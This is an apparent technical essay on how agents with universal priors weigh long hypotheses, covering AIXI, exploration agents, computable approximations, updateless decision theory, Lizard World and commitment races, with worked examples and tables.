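The theorem follows from the last step. If the agent has followed π so far and expects an average future reward greater than ε from continuing to follow it, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. If ε is 0.001, the agent will depart from π only if it expects π to earn no more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

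Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit it guesses correctly, and π gets every third digit right. AIXI with this dogmatic prior will keep following π and earn an average of one third, while random guessing would earn one half. If the agent departed from π once, the first positive reward afterwards would refute ν, which rules out any reward after a departure. But the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that departing would end its rewards for good.

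The bound on prediction loss still holds. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what other policies would have earned. The agent also makes no mistake by its own standards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments by their prior weights. Other agents can still do better in particular environments, including the real one.

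Something similar can happen to a long hypothesis even if no one has rigged the machine. Suppose the only evidence for a hypothesis with a weight of 2^-1000 would come from an experiment that costs a dollar, and that confirming the hypothesis would be worth a billion dollars. If the experiment has no other use, the agent will pay at most about 10^-292 dollars for it. The agent will never run the experiment, and the hypothesis will keep its tiny weight even if it is true.

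#### Paying for exploration

One remedy is to make an agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) examines two such agents. BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, estimates how much information it could gain by experimenting. If the amount is above a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for a stretch of time. Otherwise, it spends one step following the policy with the highest expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so smaller and smaller gains justify an experiment.

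The other agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were certain, and then picks again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε at one in 1,000, roughly one pick in 1,000 would be a hypothesis drawn from ξ without the added threat. If the agent then departed from π and received a reward, it would rule out the threat permanently.

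Leike proves that Thompson sampling's expected shortfall from the best possible policy tends to zero in every environment in the class it considers. For BayesExp, the shortfall averaged over time tends to zero. Neither result depends on the choice of reference machine, but both describe behavior only in the limit of infinite time. Thompson sampling would pick a hypothesis whose probability is 2^-1000 about once in 10^301 attempts. A test that could confirm such a hypothesis has an expected information gain of only about 10^-298 bits, so BayesExp's threshold for exploring would have to fall that low before the agent ran the test for that hypothesis alone. In any realistic time, evidence for the hypothesis would have to come from experiments that the agent ran for other reasons.

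Leike and Hutter object that exploration also requires BayesExp to take some actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the threat in the dogmatic prior were real, for instance, the agent would lose everything by testing it. The long-run guarantee would still hold, because it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current situation, and no policy could do better once the agent is in an inescapable trap.

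The agent also can't explore for a while and then stop. Leike describes a world with a safe action that gives a small reward and a path that leads nowhere until some unknown time, when it opens and leads to larger rewards. The agent has to walk some way along the path to find out whether it has opened. If it stops testing after a million attempts, it will miss a path that opens later.

### What a computable agent leaves out

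*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows by contradiction that AIXI can't run on any computer. If it could, a computable world could simulate AIXI, predict its next action and reward only agents that did something else. Anyone building something like AIXI therefore has to use an approximation, and the guarantees for long hypotheses may not hold for it.

The most direct approach is to limit the length and running time of the programs. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early report by Hutter, considers a mixture of only the environments that programs within such limits can compute. Every hypothesis with a longer program then has zero weight. If the limit is 1,000 bits, enough evidence can make a 1,000-bit hypothesis probable, but no evidence can make a 1,001-bit hypothesis probable unless some shorter program makes the same predictions over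 the relevant period.

Practical limits would be much lower, since each extra bit doubles the number of programs to run. In a year, a computer that ran a billion billion programs a second would run every program of up to about 83 bits, or roughly fourteen words of English.

AIXItl, Hutter's best-known computable version of AIXI, limits the length of policies rather than hypotheses. As *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes it, the system searches for policies with a proof that their expected reward is at least as high as they estimate. It discards policies whose programs are too long, runs the others for a limited time at each step and follows the one with the highest estimate. The proofs concern expected reward under the full universal mixture, so AIXItl doesn't strictly give long hypotheses zero weight, but it can't act on one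 if doing so would take a program longer than the limit.

The need for proofs adds a further weakness. Leike constructs a universal machine that also searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. If it found one, every policy's reward estimate would be impossibly high. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine produces the same results as an ordinary one. But any proof that a policy earns at least its estimated reward would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, which can't be proved from the axioms themselves. On this machine, AIXItl therefore finds no acceptable policy, whatever limits its designer chooses.

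One can also drop the limit on length. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes agents that consider programs of any length, provided the programs come from a class in which every computation is guaranteed to finish. This includes many hypotheses that AIXItl would exclude, but Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can include all of them.

#### Putnam's argument and the cost of computability

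Sterkenburg presents Putnam's argument as a conflict between two requirements, that a universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable. For any computable method, the argument constructs a sequence on which the method always gives the next digit a probability of at most 1/2. The method therefore loses at least 1 bit on every digit, and its total loss grows without limit. The ideal mixture's total loss on the same sequence would never exceed the length of the sequence's program.

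That program needn't be long. It contains a copy of the method and a few instructions for choosing the digits, so it is only slightly longer than the method. For a forecaster who treats every digit as a coin toss, the sequence can be endless 0s. But the program is slow, because it must run the method before choosing each digit. A computable agent can therefore give zero weight to a short hypothesis that is slow to compute, as well as to long ones.

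Leike recommends approximations of AIXI that get closer to the ideal as they receive more computing time, which AIXItl need not do. An agent of this kind could keep its past observations and add longer hypotheses over time. For each one, it could calculate how well the hypothesis would have predicted everything so far, and give it the weight it would now have if it had been included from the start. This would be awareness growth in the ordinary sense, but the agent would have a rule for setting the new hypothesis's starting probability, which the man who forgot the Mexican restaurant lacked.

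Sterkenburg explains why improving approximations don't escape Putnam's argument. The ideal method's predictions are the limit of a computation, but in general nobody can tell how close the computation is to that limit. To predict anything, the agent has to stop and use the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the procedure is a computable method and fails on some computable sequence. Without such a rule, the agent can't carry out the procedure on a computer.

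Sterkenburg also doubts that "approximate the ideal" is useful advice. Any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal for some choice of reference machine and limits. The advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as one can, and it doesn't settle which ones to leave out.

This choice underlies Neth's dilemma, which is that defenders of Solomonoff's theory can't appeal both to computable approximations and to long-run agreement between priors. Suppose Ann considers only the coin-tossing hypothesis, while Ben also gives endless 0s a probability of one in 1,024. After thirty 0s in a row, Ben thinks endless 0s about a million times more probable than coin tossing, and he confidently expects another 0. Ann still gives the next 0 a probability of one half, and no number of further 0s will change her mind. Two approximations of a universal prior can disagree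 in the same way if one leaves out a hypothesis that the other includes.

Defenders could reply that the agent's real probabilities are those of the ideal prior and that the approximation is just a way of calculating them. But it is hard to see how a machine could have probabilities that it can neither store nor act on. Defenders could instead require every approximation to leave out the same hypotheses. That might restore long-run agreement, but it would mean assuming in advance that all of those hypotheses were false.

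## Why an updateless agent may ignore a hypothesis its evidence confirms

An updateless agent never raises the weight of a long hypothesis, but it can still act on strong evidence for one. A loss that acting on the evidence would cause in another branch can stop it, because evidence in one branch does not reduce losses in another.

### Why a tiny weight usually cancels

A policy has some expected utility under each hypothesis. To get its expected utility under the prior, one multiplies each of these figures by the weight of the hypothesis and adds up the results:

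V(π) = Σ w(ν) · V_ν(π)

Hutter proves this for mixtures in general, including the universal one, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. The weights in the sum never change, but each observation narrows the part of the sum that the agent's next act can affect.

Suppose H is 1,000 bits longer than its rival R, and the agent has seen 1,020 binary digits. H predicted each digit with certainty, while under R they are coin tosses. Somebody now offers a bet that wins $1 if H is true and loses $1,000 if R is true. If w is the prior weight of R, the branch in which H is true has a prior probability of w · 2^-1000, and the branch in which R is true and the same digits come up by chance has a prior probability of w · 2^-1020. The first branch is about a million times as probable as the second, so a policy of taking the bet after these digits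 has a higher value than one of declining it. An updateful agent would also take the bet, because it would put the odds on H at about a million to one.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a post in a series on updateless decision theory (UDT), describes a useful way of splitting up the value of a policy. The idea comes from Vanessa Kosoy's work on agents that plan for the worst case. If the agent does a after some observation, then

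V(π) = λ · E(a) + b

Here λ is the probability of making the observation, E(a) is the expected utility of act a from then on, and b is the part of expected utility from branches without the observation. If the choice of a affects only E(a), then λ and b are the same for every act, so neither can change which act is best, even if λ is 2^-1000. An updateful agent would calculate E(a) in the same way and so rank the acts in the same order.

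In Hutter's model, a world responds only to what the agent has actually done, so an act in one branch cannot affect another. Hutter's formulas for the best policy therefore pick, after every history, the act with the highest expected reward from there on. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) proves a similar result for agents that hold a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. If the set meets certain conditions, the best policy agrees with the choice that is best after each observation. The paper also shows that the two can disagree after an observation to which one of the distributions gives a probability of zero.

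A weight of zero is also a special case for a single prior. If λ is zero, nothing the agent does after the observation changes the value of its policy, so the best policy could prescribe a foolish act. If λ is 2^-1000, a foolish act lowers the value slightly, so the best policy has to avoid it. Without cross-branch dependence, therefore, an updateless agent with a universal prior is no more unaware of a long hypothesis than an updateful agent is.

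### A cost that evidence can't reduce

Suppose the agent is deciding in advance whether to act on H after observing o. By acting on H, it gains G if H is true but loses M if R is true and o occurred by chance. Under R, the agent may also lose L merely because it would act on H after o, whether or not o ever occurs. For instance, someone may have predicted its policy and treated it worse as a result.

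If H is d bits longer than R, its weight is 2^-d times that of R. Dividing through by the weight of R, the agent should act on H only if

2^-d · H(o) · G > R(o) · M + L

where H(o) and R(o) are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the observation. As evidence for H piles up, R(o) falls towards zero, and the cost of a mistake falls with it. Nothing reduces L. Once R has practically ruled out what the agent sees and H has predicted it with certainty, the condition becomes

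2^-d · G > L

With a handicap of 1,000 bits, $1,000 at stake either way and L at zero, the agent acts on H after 1,001 observations that each favour H two to one. If L is one cent, no number of observations is enough, because the gain from acting on H would have to exceed about 10^299 dollars.

| Extra bits in H | Gain needed to justify a loss of $1 under R |
|---|---|
| 3 | more than $8 |
| 10 | more than $1,024 |
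| 50 | more than 10^15 dollars |
| 1,000 | more than 10^301 dollars |
| 1,800 | more than 10^542 dollars |

Hutter derives the same exchange rate by comparing the policy that is best under the prior with another that does better in some world. If the other policy does worse in only one world, its gain is at most the loss there multiplied by the ratio of that world's weight to the weight of the world where it gains. A gain in a simpler world must be smaller than the loss, but a gain in a more complex world can be larger, by a factor of two for each extra bit. The best policy may therefore give up an enormous gain in a complex world to avoid a small loss in a simple one.

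If utilities lie between 0 and 1, G can't exceed 1, so the agent ignores H whenever L is above 2^-d. Even a very slight dependence on the agent's policy is enough. Suppose that under R there is a one in a trillion chance that somebody predicts the policy, and that the prediction would cost the agent a dollar. L is then a trillionth of a dollar, and with a handicap of 1,000 bits the agent still ignores H unless acting on it gains about 10^289 dollars.

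### Chicken with a crazy opponent

In the game of Chicken that Macé and colleagues describe, when an opponent dares, Alice should yield only if the probability that he is crazy exceeds one in ten. Yielding gains her 9 against a crazy opponent and loses her 1 against a normal one, who dares only if he predicts that she would yield. So G is 9 and L is 1, and the condition is 9 · 2^-d > 1, which holds for at most three extra bits.

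| Extra bits for a crazy opponent | Probability that he is crazy | Expected loss from always daring | Expected loss from yielding | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/9 | 1.11 | 1 | Yield |
| 4 | 1/17 | 0.59 | 1 | Dare |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 0.01 | 1 | Dare |

Suppose the handicap is four bits and Alice sees her opponent dare. A normal opponent would have predicted her policy and swerved, so this one must be crazy. She is now certain they will crash unless she swerves, and swerving would save her 9. She drives on and crashes, because daring was the better policy under her prior.

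Her observation doesn't cancel out of the calculation here, because her choice affects how likely she is to make it. If she would dare back, the probability λ of seeing him dare is 1/17. If she would swerve, it is 1, since normal opponents would dare as well. (In the counterfactual mugging, λ is one half whatever the agent does, but paying raises b.)

Alice's policy of always daring isn't foolish if her prior is about right. Against 16 normal opponents and one crazy one, she loses 10 in total. If she were updateful, she would swerve whenever she saw a car coming, so every opponent would dare and she would lose 17. But if 16 of the 17 opponents were crazy, she would lose 160 by always daring.

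Even an updateless Alice could learn something from a series of separate opponents. Suppose she thinks it 1,024 times more probable that one opponent in 17 is crazy than that 16 in 17 are. The first two opponents dare, and she crashes into both. In branches that begin with two crashes, her prior implies a chance of about 24 per cent that the next opponent is crazy. Her best policy for that game alone is to yield. If each opponent cares only about his own game, nothing she does in the third can affect the first two, so she can use what she learned from them. She can't use the third opponent's move in the same way, because it may depend on how she would respond to it.

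#### Opponents who really are complicated

The lower prior weight on crazy opponents is only an illustration. "Always dare" is about as short as a driving program can be, and is probably shorter than a program that predicts Alice and works out the best reply. If the normal opponent's program were three bits longer than the crazy one's, the probability of a crazy opponent would be 8/9, and Alice would yield.

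A hypothesis about an opponent is long only if his conduct has no brief summary. Macé and colleagues suggest that an opponent might have made commitments based on ideas of fairness that the agent hasn't conceived of. Suppose Alice and a neighbour have to divide 100 units of river water, and neither gets any without a deal. A normal neighbour predicts Alice's policy and takes as much as she would concede, but settles for half if she would concede no more than that. A principled neighbour follows an intricate rule that adds 1,800 bits to his description. The rule gives Alice 40 units, and he blocks any other deal.

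Alice has watched her neighbour keep to the rule for years, often at great loss to himself. She could adopt the policy of accepting 40 units from anyone with such a record, which would gain her 40 if he is principled. But assuming the water is worth it to him, a normal neighbour who foresaw this policy would build up the same record, and she would get 10 units less from him. The expected gain, 2^-1800 times 40, is far less than 10, so her best policy is to insist on half. A normal neighbour would have foreseen that too and would not have built up the record. The record therefore proves that her neighbour is principled, but she still insists on half and gets nothing.

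Alice might do better with a broader policy of honouring any rule that a neighbour has kept at great sacrifice. The relevant weight would then be the combined weight of all the neighbours who would keep some such rule, which may be quite large because the simplest rules take only a few words. But a normal neighbour could now choose whichever rule suited him best, so L would rise as well. If he found one that left Alice a single unit, she would lose 49 by following the policy. The principled neighbour's best hope is that Alice already makes the same concession for the sake of somebody simpler, because she would then lose nothing more by making it to him.

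#### Compared with never having thought of it

An Alice who had never thought of crazy opponents would also plan to dare every time. She would be astonished to see her opponent dare, but if she stuck to her plan she would still crash. Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan even after thinking of the new possibility. They note that if Alice takes the possibility into account but gives it a prior probability below one in ten, she follows the same policy as a closed-minded agent.

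By the deletion test, an Alice with a four-bit handicap for crazy opponents is de facto unaware of them when she chooses how to drive. She still differs from the unaware Alice in what she expects to happen next, and this can matter in a choice that nobody predicts. Suppose that once the opponent has dared, she can tighten a safety harness, which no opponent takes into account. Tightening it lowers her payoff by 0.1 but reduces her loss in a crash from 10 to 4. The harness makes a difference only in the branch with a crazy opponent, where it gives her a net gain of 5.9. This is still a gain when multiplied by 1/17, and would be even if the weight were 2^-1000, so she tightens the harness.

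If we deleted crazy opponents from Alice's prior, she would have to explain what she sees in some other way. Macé and colleagues mention the possibility that the opponent swerved and Alice's senses deceived her. If that became her leading explanation, she would leave the harness loose to save 0.1, and lose 10 in the crash instead of 4.1.

### Lizard World

In Chicken, the other branch that governs Alice's choice is at least plausible. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that a broad prior will also let branches that are pure fantasy govern an updateless agent's choices.

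The essay begins with a variation on the counterfactual mugging. The predictor comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have given $10,000 every week to an agent that would have paid. If paying is right in the first week, the same calculation makes it right in every later week, so the updateless agent pays forever. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch that it knows didn't happen. Demski suspects that many readers will begin to have doubts as they imagine paying each week, and that they may feel foolish by the hundredth.

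Lizard World makes this doubt more serious, because it shows that the other branch need not be the other outcome of a fair coin toss. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful, including in what it prescribes on Earth. The one exception is that the agent may respond to the lizards' own incentive. Suppose an updateless agent starts out giving even odds to Earth and Lizard World. On Earth, a policy of paying in the ordinary counterfactual mugging is worth $450. If the lizards offer more than that for refusing, the agent refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

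Demski argues that people who discuss puzzles like the mugging tacitly assume a prior without such interference. Agents need a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which an updateless agent never discards.

A universal prior does make elaborate lizards improbable. If Lizard World takes 50 more bits to describe than Earth, the lizards have to offer about 5 × 10^17 dollars to stop the agent from paying in the mugging. With bounded utilities, they may have nothing that valuable to offer. But the lizards can outweigh a long hypothesis H with a much smaller reward. Suppose Lizard World takes 100 more bits to describe than Earth, H takes 1,000 more, and acting on H would forfeit a lizard reward of one dollar. Acting on H is then worthwhile only if it would gain about 10^271 dollars if H is true. So even when H is true and the agent has overwhelming evidence for it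 and none for lizards, the agent may still do what the lizards would have wanted.

#### Whether such worlds cancel out

One reader of the essay replied that for every world that rewards a behaviour, another may penalise it, so lizards can systematically affect how an agent behaves only if the worlds on one side outweigh those on the other. Demski conceded overstating the case but doubted that everything would cancel, and still expected many situations in which imaginary branches influenced the agent more than what it knew about its own branch.

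The objection has some force when the competing considerations are large, since lizards and anti-lizards need only cancel roughly for an agent to pay in the mugging. It has much less force for a long hypothesis. Two opposing worlds with weights near 2^-100 would have to agree to about 900 binary digits for their difference to fall below 2^-1000. Some pairs match exactly, because a program can contain one bit that determines whether the lizards reward an act or punish it. But a single unmatched program of well under 1,000 bits would be enough to prevent cancellation, and there is no reason to expect every program to have a match.

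#### Whether a good prior would exclude them

Another reader thought this problem was not specific to updateless agents. An updateful agent might also believe in a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so might never eat apples. The reader suggested that the remedy in both cases is a reasonable prior that gives such beings a low probability, and that finding one is a task for philosophy.

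Demski thinks that updateless agents have the harder problem. An updateful agent can use evidence to revise its belief in the apple-hating God, and its designers can train it to have more sensible expectations. An updateless agent still judges its policies by the hypothesis's prior weight, whatever evidence or training it receives later. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't reliably help, because the lizards may reward behaviour across a great many worlds. Their program then doesn't need to single out Earth, so it can leave out the few hundred bits that would specify Earth's location.

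Demski acknowledges that if utility has an upper bound, the more worlds the lizards' rewards cover, the less each world can add to the total. The lizards could avoid this problem by rewarding only agents with an unbroken record, so that one lapse anywhere loses the agent the whole reward. But this threat fails if paying in an ordinary mugging on Earth is worth more to the agent than the whole lizard reward. The agent will then pay and break its record, after which it has no lizard reward left to lose by acting on H.

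Giving lizards a low probability protects a long hypothesis from them only if that probability is low compared with 2^-1000. A universal prior can't exclude lizards, because it includes every computable world. A designer who removed them would have to recognise each one as nonsense beforehand, and Demski doubts that anyone can do this without learning from experience.

The essay's imaginary critic objects more fundamentally that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own branch only when it has a good reason, and that it has no choice but to trust its own prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior isn't automatically a good reason. In a puzzle such as the mugging, we stipulate that the prior describes the situation correctly. We have made no such stipulation for an agent that starts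 with a universal prior, and that agent may have grounds to expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones.

### When the dependence lies in the agent's values

A branch can influence what an agent does elsewhere even if nobody predicts or rewards anything, because the agent might care about what happens in other branches. In a reply to a reader, Demski gives the example of an AI that will learn whether people value puppies or rainbows, and that starts by giving the two possibilities even odds. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, but a universe full of puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

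| Policy | Expected value if each hypothesis concerns only its own universe | Expected value if each also concerns the other universe |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the updateless AI learns what people value and acts on it. In the last column, puppies are worth making wherever the puppy hypothesis is true or might have been true, and the same goes for rainbows. The best policy is then to make rainbows everywhere, even for people who turn out to want puppies, because acting on the evidence for puppies gains 90 if people value puppies but loses 100 if they value rainbows. The condition 2^-d · G > L therefore fails even when d = 0, and each extra bit in the puppy hypothesis halves the left side.

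Demski calls hypotheses like those in the last column nosy neighbours. The reader wasn't sure that they made sense, since it is odd to value paperclips in the very world where one values staples instead. Yet someone considering a world where torture is valued may reasonably hope that it doesn't happen there. Demski argues more abstractly that a system of values can cover what happens in many universes, for example by assigning value to mathematical statements, and that there is nothing mathematically wrong with this. The discussion of *Geometric UDT* raises the same worry, that an updateless AI would maximise an average over all the values it might have learned, which would prevent it from learning any of them. One participant observes that hoping otherwise requires assuming that the hypotheses aren't nosy.

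### Whether updateless agents fail to learn

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, generalizes from games like Chicken that information helps an agent respond to its situation, but a response that others can foresee gives them power over the agent. If the other driver knows that an agent will always swerve when he goes straight, he can safely go straight. Every piece of information presents this trade-off, and in a few places the post describes an updateless agent as afraid to learn anything that might weaken its position.

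Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, objected that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this description. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning means "reacting to new information the way your past self would want you to", so it has no need to stay ignorant. The only exception he allowed was for a perverse agent that punishes others for knowing something, to its own detriment. He argued that information can instead harm updateful agents, because it sets them at odds with their earlier plans and with what they would have done in other branches.

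Soto agreed that updateless agents take in information and often act on it, and admitted that the frightened agent was something of a caricature. An updateless agent asks in advance whether its later actions should depend on a given piece of information, and its prior may well favour letting them. But no rule can settle this for all agents, because the answer depends on each agent's prior. Agents with different priors may adopt conflicting policies, and an agent whose prior is badly wrong may be unable to avoid the consequences.

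Yudkowsky is right about what the agent knows. Alice crashes even though she knows that her opponent is crazy, and she would tighten her harness, place bets and plan her next journey accordingly. The cancellation result supports him for a wide range of decisions, in which an updateless agent uses evidence exactly as an updateful one does.

But the cases that trouble Soto don't require perverse agents. The normal driver in Chicken gains by daring against anyone who would swerve, and the normal neighbour gains water. Both exploit what Alice would do with her knowledge rather than punishing her for having it, so she has to decide by her prior weights whether to use it. Soto is right about this, and a universal prior makes the problem severe for long hypotheses. If a hypothesis has a prior weight 2^1000 times smaller than its rival's, even a trivial loss in the rival's branch outweighs any ordinary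 gain from acting on the evidence.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If the procedure for deciding depended on all the information, others could exploit it, and if it didn't, the agent would be back to following its prior. Another reader suggested that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updateful one, since it can adopt an updateful policy whenever that seems better. But the updateful policy has to seem better according to the prior, and Soto had already argued in the same exchange that an agent's prior covers far less than the agent would need to know to commit itself for good.

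A universal prior doesn't have this gap, since it includes every computable opponent Alice could meet. She still crashes if the crazy opponent's hypothesis is four bits longer, which cuts its prior weight by a factor of 16. Adding him to a prior that lacked him would prevent the crash only if he were given a probability above one in ten.

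## Ways to give long hypotheses a say in an updateless agent's choices

An updateless agent won't act on a long hypothesis H, however strong the evidence for H becomes, if a policy of doing so would lose too much utility under a shorter rival R. To give H more influence, a designer has to change the prior or stop ranking policies by their expected utility under it.

### Committing later

An agent could update in the ordinary way for a while and only then fix its prior. Each observation before that point that favours H two to one reduces H's handicap by one bit. If H starts 1,000 bits behind, with $1,000 to gain and one cent to lose, 984 such observations are enough for later evidence to lead the agent to act on H. If the agent fixes its prior after only 500, H stays 500 bits behind forever, and a loss of $1 would then be justified only by a gain of at least about 3 × 10^150 dollars.

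Waiting can put an agent at a disadvantage, though. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent makes threats whenever it expects them to work and gives in to credible threats from others. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. When two of these agents divide a pie, the first to commit to taking a large share can get it, because the other then does best by accepting the rest. Kokotajlo describes going updateless as making many commitments at once, so the incentive to commit early also applies to fixing a prior.

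An agent moves second if it knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own, even if it predicted that commitment before the other made it. Thinking for longer is therefore risky in itself, since the agent may work out what its opponent will insist on and then conform.

Kokotajlo gives an example of how such a race can end. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. Years later they meet and can't avoid all-out war. Both would have done better if they had learned more before committing, but each had a reason to commit before the other did. Such races are especially bad for long hypotheses, because an agent that commits after a handful of observations keeps nearly all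 of the handicap its prior gives them.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent systems could escape the race because an agent can resist influence by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

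Even when nobody is racing, an agent that waits faces Soto's trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. Suppose Alice watches her neighbour at the river for years before she fixes her prior. His record then counts as evidence and she accepts his rule, so a normal neighbour can exploit her by building up the same record. Alice is updateful about everything she learned before the cut-off. Soto adds that no agent ever knows enough to stop, because there is always more to learn and it is hard to judge in advance which information will help.

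### Rewriting the prior

Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness, which lets an agent commit early and correct its prior later. They compare three ways an updateless agent might respond when its awareness grows.

A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan, so it is consistent over time. But the plan may turn out to be impossible, for instance if the agent learns of a rule that forbids one of the planned moves.

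An ex-ante optimal agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best according to that prior, among the policies consistent with its past actions. It doesn't condition the new prior on its evidence.

An unexploitable agent revises its policy in the same way unless doing so would let an opponent exploit it, in which case it keeps its old policy.

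Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents, and the idea occurs to her when her opponent dares. If she divides her prior equally between normal and crazy opponents, her expected loss is 5 if she always dares and 1 if she yields. The ex-ante optimal Alice therefore yields. But a normal opponent who foresees this will dare to give her the idea, and she will lose 1 to him instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent can gain by making it aware of something that leads it to favor policies that do worse against that opponent than its old ones. The unexploitable Alice keeps daring, even though her expected loss is 5 under the prior she now endorses.

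No agent can always be both optimal by its revised prior and unexploitable. Macé and colleagues prefer optimality. They add that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, either to save computation or because it expects to acquire beliefs it doesn't endorse now. It might also find that others respond better to a closed-minded agent, perhaps because they can simulate one more easily.

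#### When the prior already contains everything

An agent with a universal prior never becomes aware of a new computable hypothesis, so nothing triggers the revision and the three versions behave identically. Alice still crashes if her prior gives crazy opponents a four-bit handicap, but she would swerve if she had never thought of them and, once she did, gave both kinds of opponent equal weight. So having the right hypothesis in the prior at a low weight can be worse than not having it at all.

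The unaware Alice avoids the crash because of the rule she uses to set the new hypothesis's weight. If she set it by description length, she too would crash. Macé and colleagues also discuss reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent preserves the odds between its old hypotheses when it thinks of a new one. Critics reply that a new hypothesis may change how the old ones compare. Reverse Bayesianism also doesn't specify how much weight the new hypothesis should get, and whether Alice swerves depends on that weight.

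A computable agent has gaps in its prior, so its awareness can grow. If it fills each gap with the weight that a universal prior would give, it neglects the same long hypotheses. Adding hypotheses along the way can also cause trouble for an agent that updates. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2022) shows that the formal system from which open-minded updatelessness takes its name loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will converge on those of the true hypothesis.

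#### Reflecting on how to set priors

Macé and colleagues also mention that a young agent's prior may be arbitrary, or may rest on principles the agent would reject on reflection. They therefore find it plausible that the agent should revisit its commitments when it discovers better principles, but they leave the details to future work.

Alice, who has a universal prior, might decide that description length is a poor guide to what drivers are like, and that she should consider the evolutionary processes that produce them, as Macé and colleagues suggest. If she concludes that these processes make one driver in five crazy, she will swerve.

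Reflection can't do this for every intricate rule that a neighbour might follow, because nearly all of them must have tiny weights under any prior. A general principle might still raise the weight of the whole class. Suppose Alice resolves to accept 40 units or more from any neighbour who has kept to a rule at great loss to themselves, whatever the rule is. A normal neighbour can still take only 10 extra units from her, because she refuses to go below 40. If every neighbour is either normal or principled, Alice gains on average from this policy when principled neighbours have a combined weight above one in five. Reflection on where ideas of fairness come from could plausibly raise the weight that far, even if Alice had never thought of her own neighbour's rule.

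It is harder to say when a revision counts as reflection. If Alice thinks of a new principle only after seeing her neighbour's record, and the principle favours just the neighbours whom the record supports, she has updated on the evidence, even if she calls it reflection. A normal neighbour could then exploit her as he would any updateful agent. She could ask whether she would have endorsed the principle if she had seen a different record, but that is hard to judge after seeing the actual one.

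#### Planted possibilities

Kokotajlo's objection to open-minded updatelessness is that opponents can influence what an agent becomes aware of. Someone might make a threat that the agent had never imagined. The agent doesn't update on the threat, but it is now aware of such threats, gives them substantial prior weight, and concludes that it should have planned to give in all along. Agents would then race to commit to outlandish strategies so that other agents would include those strategies in their priors.

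A coauthor of the proposal replied that if the agent had been aware of such opponents from the start, it would have wanted to give in, and others would have wanted to take advantage of that. On this view, the agent is no worse off than if everybody had been fully aware, and other agents have an incentive to make it aware only of things it would have wanted to consider anyway. Kokotajlo asked why this was less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which people threaten someone because they know the person gives in.

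The reply works if the agent sets the prior it would have set without the threat. But an agent that has just received a threat may give threats more weight than it would on calm reflection, and an opponent could count on this.

Opponents can't plant a computable strategy in a universal prior, because the prior already contains every computable strategy and using one doesn't change its weight. But for the same reason, a true hypothesis can't gain weight by making correct predictions. If the agent can also revise its prior in light of new principles, opponents can try to plant arguments for principles that suit them.

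### Learning with a delay

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the essay that introduced Lizard World, considers an agent that takes evidence into account only after a delay. Let P_t be the probabilities the agent would have if it updated on everything it has seen up to step t. Under a requirement Demski calls eventual learning, at step t the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) is usually earlier than t and grows without limit. The agent has then updated on its older observations but remains updateless about recent ones.

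The delay can be long or short. In the earlier example, a hypothesis H is 1,000 bits longer than its rival, each observation favours H two to one, $1,000 is at stake either way, and the cross-branch loss is one cent. Suppose the agent also sees a coin toss at step 100, and a predictor asks it at every step from then on to pay for the sake of the other outcome.

| Probabilities in use at step t | Step at which the agent acts on H | How long it goes on paying |
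|---|---|---|
| P_t (fully updateful) | 1,001 | Not at all |
| P_(t/2) | 1,968 | 100 steps |
| P_(t/100) | 98,400 | 9,900 steps |
| P_(log₂ t) | About 10^296 | About 10^30 steps |
| P_0 (fully updateless) | Never | Forever |

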